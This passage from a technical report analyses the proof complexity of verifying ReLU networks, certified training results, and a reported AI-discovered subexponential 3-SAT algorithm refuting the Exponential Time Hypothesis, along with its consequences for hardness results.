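which is true whenever p and q are both less than n/2. The bound therefore stays at 0 until p or q reaches (n + 1)/2. Every leaf of the tree is at least (n + 1)/2 splits deep, so the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves, or about 2 × 10^15 for n = 101.

The exact number of leaves is higher. Once p or q reaches (n + 1)/2, the rounding argument applied to those inputs alone raises the bound to 1/2, which closes the case. A branch of the tree therefore ends like a best-of-n match, as soon as one side has (n + 1)/2 wins. The number of leaves is the number of possible sequences of wins in such a match, which is the binomial coefficient "n + 1 choose (n + 1)/2".

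| n | Shallowest leaf | 2^((n+1)/2) | Exact number of leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 splits | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 6 splits | 64 | 924 |
| 31 | 16 splits | 65,536 | about 600 million |
| 101 | 51 splits | about 2 × 10^15 | about 4 × 10^29 |

The size of the tree depends only on the counts p and q, so the order of splits on the min units doesn't change it. Splitting on the sign of Σ xᵢ − n/2 doesn't help, because this quantity is 0 at the point that keeps the bound at 0, so the point satisfies both cases. Fitting the slopes α doesn't help either, because no linear lower bound on a single unit is tighter than that unit's triangle relaxation.

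If a verifier cuts the range of an input somewhere other than 1/2, the lower bound still holds, but the exact count does not. The allowed inputs form a cube with 2^n corners, and every corner must lie in some leaf. By the same argument as before, a leaf can have a bound above 0 only if the cuts exclude 0 or 1 for at least (n + 1)/2 inputs. Such a leaf contains at most 2^((n−1)/2) corners, so there must be at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. Some verifiers narrow the ranges of the remaining inputs by assuming that a counterexample exists. With sign splits, that closes each branch one step sooner, as if n were smaller by 2.

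f is therefore hard for case trees in the same way that the pigeonhole formula is hard for resolution. Even a perfect guide for the splits would save no work, but a stronger proof system makes the problem easy. The rounding argument is simple enough for a short Lean proof that covers every odd n. Applying that proof to a particular network file would only require checking that the file's weights compute f.

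A relaxation that covers several units together can also avoid the tree. The single inequality "first term plus second term is at least 1/2" settles the question, but it has to involve all n min units. If a relaxation covers only n − 1 of them together with the sum, half of those n − 1 inputs can be 0 and half can be 1, with the last input at 1/2. Averaging over all such choices gives the point with every input at 1/2, where the bound is still 0. α,β-CROWN adds inequalities that link several units (*cutting planes*), so it might add the right one, but that would improve its bounds rather than its choice of splits.

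### Networks with no short proof at all

The short proof of f exists because someone designed f around a simple argument. A trained network might not have such a structure, and some networks may have no short proof in any proof system.

Bunel and colleagues credit Guy Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. Let each input stand for a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For a clause such as x ∨ ¬y ∨ z, add the unit

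ReLU(1 − x − (1 − y) − z) = ReLU(y − x − z).

When the inputs are zeros and ones, this unit is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's output is the sum of these units over all clauses, plus the terms min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ), which are all 0 only when every input is 0 or 1. The output can reach 0 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so "the output is always positive" is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

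Deciding whether a counterexample exists is also in NP. A counterexample determines the sign of each unit's input. Once those signs are fixed, the remaining conditions are linear inequalities, and if they have a solution, they have one with a polynomial number of digits. The problem is therefore NP-complete.

If NP and coNP differ, then in every proof system some true safety properties have only long proofs. Better splits, better bounds or a better theorem prover could not change that.

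Formulas encoded as networks can still be easy to solve in practice. One competition benchmark consists of 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded in much this way. Four tools solved all of them, including the 50 unsatisfiable ones, with an average time limit of 100 seconds. These formulas are small compared with those that SAT solvers can handle.

The theorem is about the worst case, and most of the competition's properties are evidently easier, since the winner left only 209 of 3,373 unsettled. But benchmark designers choose properties that suit the verifiers and the time limits. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, they first removed inputs that a simple bound could settle, which makes the remaining set harder than average. Elsewhere they simplified the networks, for example by giving the transformers fewer layers. A success rate on these benchmarks is therefore weak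 evidence about networks designed for other purposes. The unsettled properties, like the failed searches on open conjectures, are ambiguous evidence about whether short proofs exist.

### Networks trained to be easy to verify

A developer can change the network being verified, while a mathematician has to prove the conjecture as it stands. The theorem establishes only that some safe networks have no short proof, so a developer could look for a network that is safe and useful and has a short proof.

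How easy a network is to verify depends on its weights as well as the function it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University demonstrated this with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable units while computing exactly the same function. This makes the same property harder to prove.

*Certified training* tries to make networks easier to verify. A common method computes crude bounds on the network's output during training and penalizes the network when they are loose, so it learns weights for which bounds that are quick to compute work well. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way. He then used α,β-CROWN to test whether small changes to the pixels could alter each network's answer on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. A change of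 2/255 means that each colour value may move by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Dataset and allowed change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
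| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training for certification mostly achieved its aim, since only 5 per cent of the 60,000 runs timed out, but it greatly reduced accuracy. The standard network scored about 84 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 57 per cent at 8/255, whereas ordinary classifiers have exceeded 95 per cent for years. Kaulen's results include no ordinary network of the same design, so they don't show exactly how much accuracy was lost. Part of the loss also comes from making a network resist altered images, whether or not anyone proves that it does.

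In the first two rows, widening the network made it slightly more accurate but lowered the share of images proved robust by almost six percentage points and more than doubled the number of timeouts. If every image that timed out were robust, the true share would be 74.6 per cent for the wide network and 72.6 per cent for the standard one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but a developer who needs a proof would have to choose the standard one.

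Even these networks need many splits on their harder inputs. Kaulen picked 60 of the properties for the 2026 competition, deliberately including some that had timed out. Given about six minutes per property, α,β-CROWN proved 27 and refuted 11, while SuperSimple, which never splits, proved none.

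## An AI-found algorithm: the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which every clause has at most three literals. For a formula with n variables, both algorithms count the satisfying assignments in time 2^(o(n)), so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. These results contradict the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case.

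If the count is zero, the formula is unsatisfiable, and a record of the run is a proof of that. The new algorithms therefore put an upper bound on the length of the shortest proofs of unsatisfiability. Learned provers and solver guides only reduce the computation needed to find proofs in systems that people had already designed.

### Two discoveries and their cost

OpenAI announced its result on 26 October. The algorithm takes time

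2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

up to a factor polynomial in the size of the formula. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the bound improves to 2^(O(n/√(log n))). Both bounds also hold for clauses of any fixed length k. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that is still 2^(o(n)). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked that the Lean statement means what OpenAI intended.

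Anthropic released its own algorithm and Lean proof at almost the same time. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

That is a small number of tokens for such a result. Goedel-Prover-V2, which started each attempt from scratch, generated more for each Putnam problem it solved. But one model's tokens can take far more computation than another's, and Anthropic's figure excludes training and any failed searches on other open problems.

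Simpler proofs followed quickly. John D. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that Shiva Kintali posted one on the day of OpenAI's announcement. For every fixed ε > 0, it gives an algorithm with running time 2^(εn) up to a polynomial factor, which is enough to refute ETH. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of 18 pages, compared with about 60 for OpenAI's. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalize them.

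### Counting by changing the formula

If a formula's variables could be split into two equal halves with no clause containing variables from both, one could count the solutions for each half separately and multiply the counts. For 100 variables, this means trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split this way, because any division of the variables leaves many clauses with variables on both sides. OpenAI's algorithm alters the formula until it does split, then works back to the original count. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the method using little more than school algebra.

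Each clause scores 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of all the scores is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so adding up these products over all assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments. Each score can be written as a polynomial, such as 1 − x(1 − z) for ¬x ∨ z, which also has a value when x is a fraction. The algorithm can therefore replace x in some clauses with a blend of variables that depends on a number T. At T = 0 the blend is just x, and at certain other values of T the formula splits.

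The method works on the four-clause formula from the start of the report:

(x ∨ y), (x ∨ ¬y), (¬x ∨ z), (¬x ∨ ¬z).

The first two clauses share only x with the last two. In the last two, replace x by (1 − T)x + Tz, and let H(T) be the resulting sum.

- At T = 1, the last two clauses become (¬z ∨ z), which is always true, and (¬z ∨ ¬z), which requires z to be false. That leaves one good value for z. The first two clauses require x to be true and allow either value of y, so x and y have two good settings. Hence H(1) = 2 × 1 = 2.
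- Each altered score is linear in T, so H has degree at most 2. Its value, slope and second derivative at T = 1 determine it completely. The slope is 2 and the second derivative is 0.
- Working back to T = 0 gives H(0) = H(1) − H′(1) + H″(1)/2 = 2 − 2 + 0 = 0.

The formula therefore has no satisfying assignment. (In full, H(T) = 2T.)

Most of the difficulty is in the derivatives. The blend (1 − T)x + Tz changes at the rate z − x, which again involves variables from both groups. Computing derivatives requires a separate method, and the computation it requires rises steeply with the number of derivatives.

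In a large formula, no value of T breaks every link between the groups. The algorithm therefore lets a clause depend on a few summaries of the other groups, such as how many of a group's variables are true. Fixing these summaries makes the groups independent, so the algorithm goes through every combination of their values and counts each group separately.

It first makes sure that no variable occurs in more than three clauses. A standard technique called *sparsification* splits the formula into many formulas with fewer clauses. Any variable that still occurs too often is then replaced by several copies, with extra clauses that force the copies to agree. The degree of H is then at most 3nR, where R is the highest degree of any blend.

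The rest is a matter of balance. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries, and using fewer values of T means computing more derivatives at each. OpenAI's construction uses about √(log n)/(log log n)² groups, about log n/log log n values of T, and blends of degree about √(log n). Dividing the degree of H by the number of values of T gives the number of derivatives needed at each,

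3n√(log n) ÷ (log n / log log n) = 3n log log n/√(log n),

which is a shrinking fraction of n. Counting the groups, trying the summaries and computing the derivatives then each take time 2^(O(n(log log n)²/√(log n))). An appendix to OpenAI's paper removes one factor of log log n from the exponent by a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

Anthropic's algorithm also works with tables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes it as a sum over a network of K nodes in which every two nodes share a string of bits. Each node holds a table of numbers, and the algorithm adds up the products of the table entries over all possible strings. It rewrites the condition that two nodes agree on their shared bits as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes less computation to evaluate. It then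 merges groups of nodes and repeats the process.

One level of this recursion squares the number of nodes, K, and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K). Because K can be as large as a fixed power of the number of clauses m, the total time is 2^(O(m/√(log m))).

### The record of a run as a proof

The record of a run that returns zero, together with the correctness theorem, certifies that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula therefore has a certificate of length 2^(o(n)).

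By contrast, resolution almost always needs 2^(cn) clauses to refute a random unsatisfiable formula with a fixed number of clauses per variable. The better bound, 2^(O(n/√(log n))), applies to these formulas, so for large enough n the certificate is shorter than any resolution refutation. This doesn't contradict the lower bound for resolution, because the algorithm adds and multiplies numbers and reconstructs polynomials instead of deriving clauses from clauses. Cook's definitions had already shortened the refutation of the pigeonhole formula by moving to a stronger system, but they were specific to that formula, while the new certificates work for every 3-SAT formula.

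Certificates like these contradict the *nondeterministic strong exponential time hypothesis*, which states that for every ε above 0 there is a clause length k for which no proof system has refutations of length 2^((1−ε)n) for all unsatisfiable formulas. OpenAI's bound holds for every fixed k, so this conjecture is false too.

Finding one of these certificates takes about as long as writing it down, because the algorithm never has to guess. The time therefore depends mainly on the certificate's length, and a neural network guiding the algorithm would have no wrong guesses to prevent.

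A result by Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends the saving to proof search in general. A nondeterministic Turing machine is a theoretical computer that can guess, for example by guessing a proof and then checking it. They show that if such a machine takes t steps, an ordinary algorithm can do the same job in time

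2^(O(t log log t/√(log t))).

If checking a proof takes t steps, finding it by trying every possible string takes time 2^(O(t)). The new result lets a program find a proof in time 2^(o(t)) by building it one symbol at a time, checking at each step whether the symbols so far can be completed into a proof. This applies to any proof system, but the time is still far from polynomial in t.

### Short conversations instead of long certificates

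A much shorter exchange can convince someone that a formula is unsatisfiable, if they can ask questions. In the *sum-check protocol*, a powerful prover claims that a formula has K satisfying assignments, and a verifier with little computing power tests the claim. The verifier uses a polynomial g, the product of the clause scores, and calculates with remainders after division by a large prime p.

1. The prover adds up g over all values of every variable except the first, and sends the result as a polynomial g₁ in that one variable.
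2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = K, then picks a random number r₁ and sets the first variable to it.
3. They repeat this for the second variable, where the two values must add up to g₁(r₁), and so on.
4. At the end, every variable has a random value, and the verifier calculates g at that one point.

A false claim passes with probability at most 3m/p. The protocol uses a p above 2^n, so the probability is less than 10^(−86) for a formula with 300 variables and 1,800 clauses.

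The usual way to compute the prover's messages takes exponential time. After the first round, the prover has to add up weighted products instead of counting assignments, so a faster counting algorithm doesn't immediately help. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) shows that the new algorithms can handle the weights. For formulas with O(n) clauses, the prover now runs in time 2^(O(n/√(log n))), and the verifier still runs in polynomial time.

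The conversation is short, but it is not a proof in Cook and Reckhow's sense. Anyone who knew the random numbers in advance could forge a transcript, so a written copy would not convince a third person.

### How large a formula has to be

The O in the exponent hides a constant. The next table sets that constant to 1, uses base-2 logarithms and ignores the polynomial factor.

| Number of variables | Exponent in OpenAI's bound |
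| --- | --- |
| 2^16 (65,536) | n |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 0.97n |
| 2^100 (about 10^30) | 0.66n |
| 2^1000 (about 10^301) | 0.32n |

For a formula with a million variables, the new bound barely improves on trying every assignment, which takes 2^n steps for n variables. Cook mentions a 1985 algorithm that takes about 2^(0.69n) steps, and the new bound doesn't beat it until n reaches about 2^86.

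The true constants are much larger than 1. Szeider calculates that the algorithm in OpenAI's appendix tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and that the version in the main text does the same for formulas with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. Dias and Lima calculate the size at which OpenAI's proven running time becomes better than 2^n, which is even larger. The table gives their result and Majdoddin's for formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, about the ratio at which random formulas go from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.

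| Algorithm | Proven gain over trying every assignment |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's, from the appendix | only above 2^(5.3 × 10^11) variables |
| Anthropic's, as formalized in Lean | from about 2^552,040 clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | from about 2^10,766 clauses |

The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, or about 2^266, so nobody will ever write down formulas of these sizes. Careful engineering has lowered Anthropic's threshold a long way, but Majdoddin proves that, for 3-SAT in general, no algorithm that merges the nodes in the same gridlike pattern can beat the best older methods below about 2^6000 variables, whatever its constants.

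Resolution therefore still gives shorter proofs at practical sizes. OpenAI's algorithm would try all 2^400 (about 10^120) assignments on the 400-variable random formulas that March refuted in under half a minute on average.

### Why polynomial certificates are still far off

The new certificates grow faster than any polynomial, so they are far from settling whether NP equals coNP. Even if the exponent were n^0.99 instead of n log log n/√(log n), which would make the algorithm far faster for large n, the certificates would still grow faster than any polynomial.

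Dias and Lima also prove that better tuning cannot make the main version of OpenAI's algorithm run in polynomial time. In the example, the blend (1 − T)x + Tz gave x the weight 1 − T, which is 1 at T = 0 and 0 at T = 1, where the link breaks. In general, every occurrence of a variable in a clause has a weight that is a polynomial in T and equals 1 at T = 0.

The product of all the weights has a low enough degree for the reconstruction step to recover its value at T = 0 exactly. If, at every value of T the algorithm uses, the number of weights equal to 0 exceeded the order of the highest derivative it computes there, the product and all those derivatives would be 0, and the reconstruction would return 0. But the product is 1 at T = 0. So at some value of T the algorithm uses, only a few links break, and a densely connected formula doesn't split there.

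For random formulas with more than three clauses per variable, the algorithm almost always takes at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c > 0, if it still counts each group by trying its assignments. Like Haken's theorem, this result applies only to one method and doesn't show that the problem itself is hard. It also doesn't cover the version in OpenAI's appendix.

### Which hardness results lose their support

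Theorists had used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard. A typical argument shows that a fast algorithm for some problem would give a 2^(o(n)) algorithm for 3-SAT, which ETH ruled out. Other arguments used the strong version, SETH, the hypothesis that the time needed for k-SAT gets arbitrarily close to 2^n as k grows. SETH implies ETH, so it is false as well.

| Assumption | Status | A conclusion that depends on it |
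| --- | --- | --- |
| ETH | false | finding k mutually linked points in a network of n points takes time n^(ck), for some c above 0 |
| SETH | false | finding two perpendicular vectors among n takes time close to n² |
| Nondeterministic SETH | false | SETH cannot explain why certain other problems seem hard |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | open | planar 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^0.49) |
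| Some NP problems have no 2^(n^(o(1))) algorithm | open | no program can automate resolution in time 2^(n^(o(1))) |
| P ≠ NP | open | no polynomial-time algorithm verifies every ReLU network |
| None | proved | resolution needs exponentially long refutations of random formulas |

Lance Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity that a conclusion isn't false just because it has lost its support. Now that SETH has failed, the argument that there is no faster way to find perpendicular vectors no longer works, and someone has to find another, but this doesn't show that a faster way exists.

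Many of the ETH results still hold with slightly weaker bounds. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues replace ETH with the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any ε above 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of L.

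Planar 3-SAT, in which the formula can be drawn without crossing lines, is an example of how the Satisfiability Hypothesis can replace ETH. A known reduction turns any 3-SAT formula of size s into a planar one of size N, where N is about s². If planar 3-SAT could be solved in time 2^(N^0.49), the original formula could be solved in time about 2^(s^0.98), which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. ETH had ruled out anything faster than 2^(c√N) for some constant c, so the new lower bound is only slightly weaker.

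The replacement erases logarithmic factors, which some results depend on. In one example, the points of a network form a grid of k rows and k columns, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to one another. Trying every choice takes time 2^(O(k log k)). ETH implied that this is essentially optimal, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out only 2^(k^(1−ε)). The refutation doesn't provide a faster algorithm for this problem either because, according to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the direct translations into SAT need either too many variables or ever longer clauses.

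### Bounds for network verification

The refutation of ETH weakens some results on the hardness of verifying neural networks but not others, depending on what they assume. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer and one output. The proof doesn't use ETH, and the conclusion that no polynomial-time verifier handles every such network needs only P ≠ NP, so it is as well supported as before. The same is true of the theorem that checking a network for bad inputs is NP-complete even with four neurons per layer.

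The refutation of ETH also removes the support for a more precise bound. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network can ever give a positive output. If the network has d inputs and ℓ layers, and its description takes N bits, a known algorithm runs in time N^((ℓ−1)d + O(1)). Assuming ETH, the exponent has to grow in proportion to (ℓ + d)² in the worst case, which would make the known algorithm essentially the best possible. It may still be, but this can no longer be derived from ETH. Brunner and colleagues' replacement doesn't directly help, because it covers running times with the parameter in the exponent of 2, and here the parameters are in the exponent of N.

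*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) used ETH to show that estimating a network's robustness, even to within a factor of about ln n for n hidden neurons, takes time at least 2^(n^c) for some constant c above 0. The Satisfiability Hypothesis should still give a weaker bound of the same form, with a slightly smaller c, as long as the reduction from 3-SAT takes polynomial time for a fixed approximation factor.

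The new algorithms don't speed up verification in any obvious way, because they save so little that a modest increase in the number of variables cancels the benefit. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution has to be a connected part of a graph. A natural translation into SAT uses about n log n variables for a graph with n vertices. With that many variables, OpenAI's bound has an exponent of about n√(log n) log log n, which is worse than n. Translating a ReLU network into SAT takes at least one variable for every bit of every number the network computes, so solving the translated problem is likely to be slower than trying all 2^m sign patterns of the network's m unstable units.
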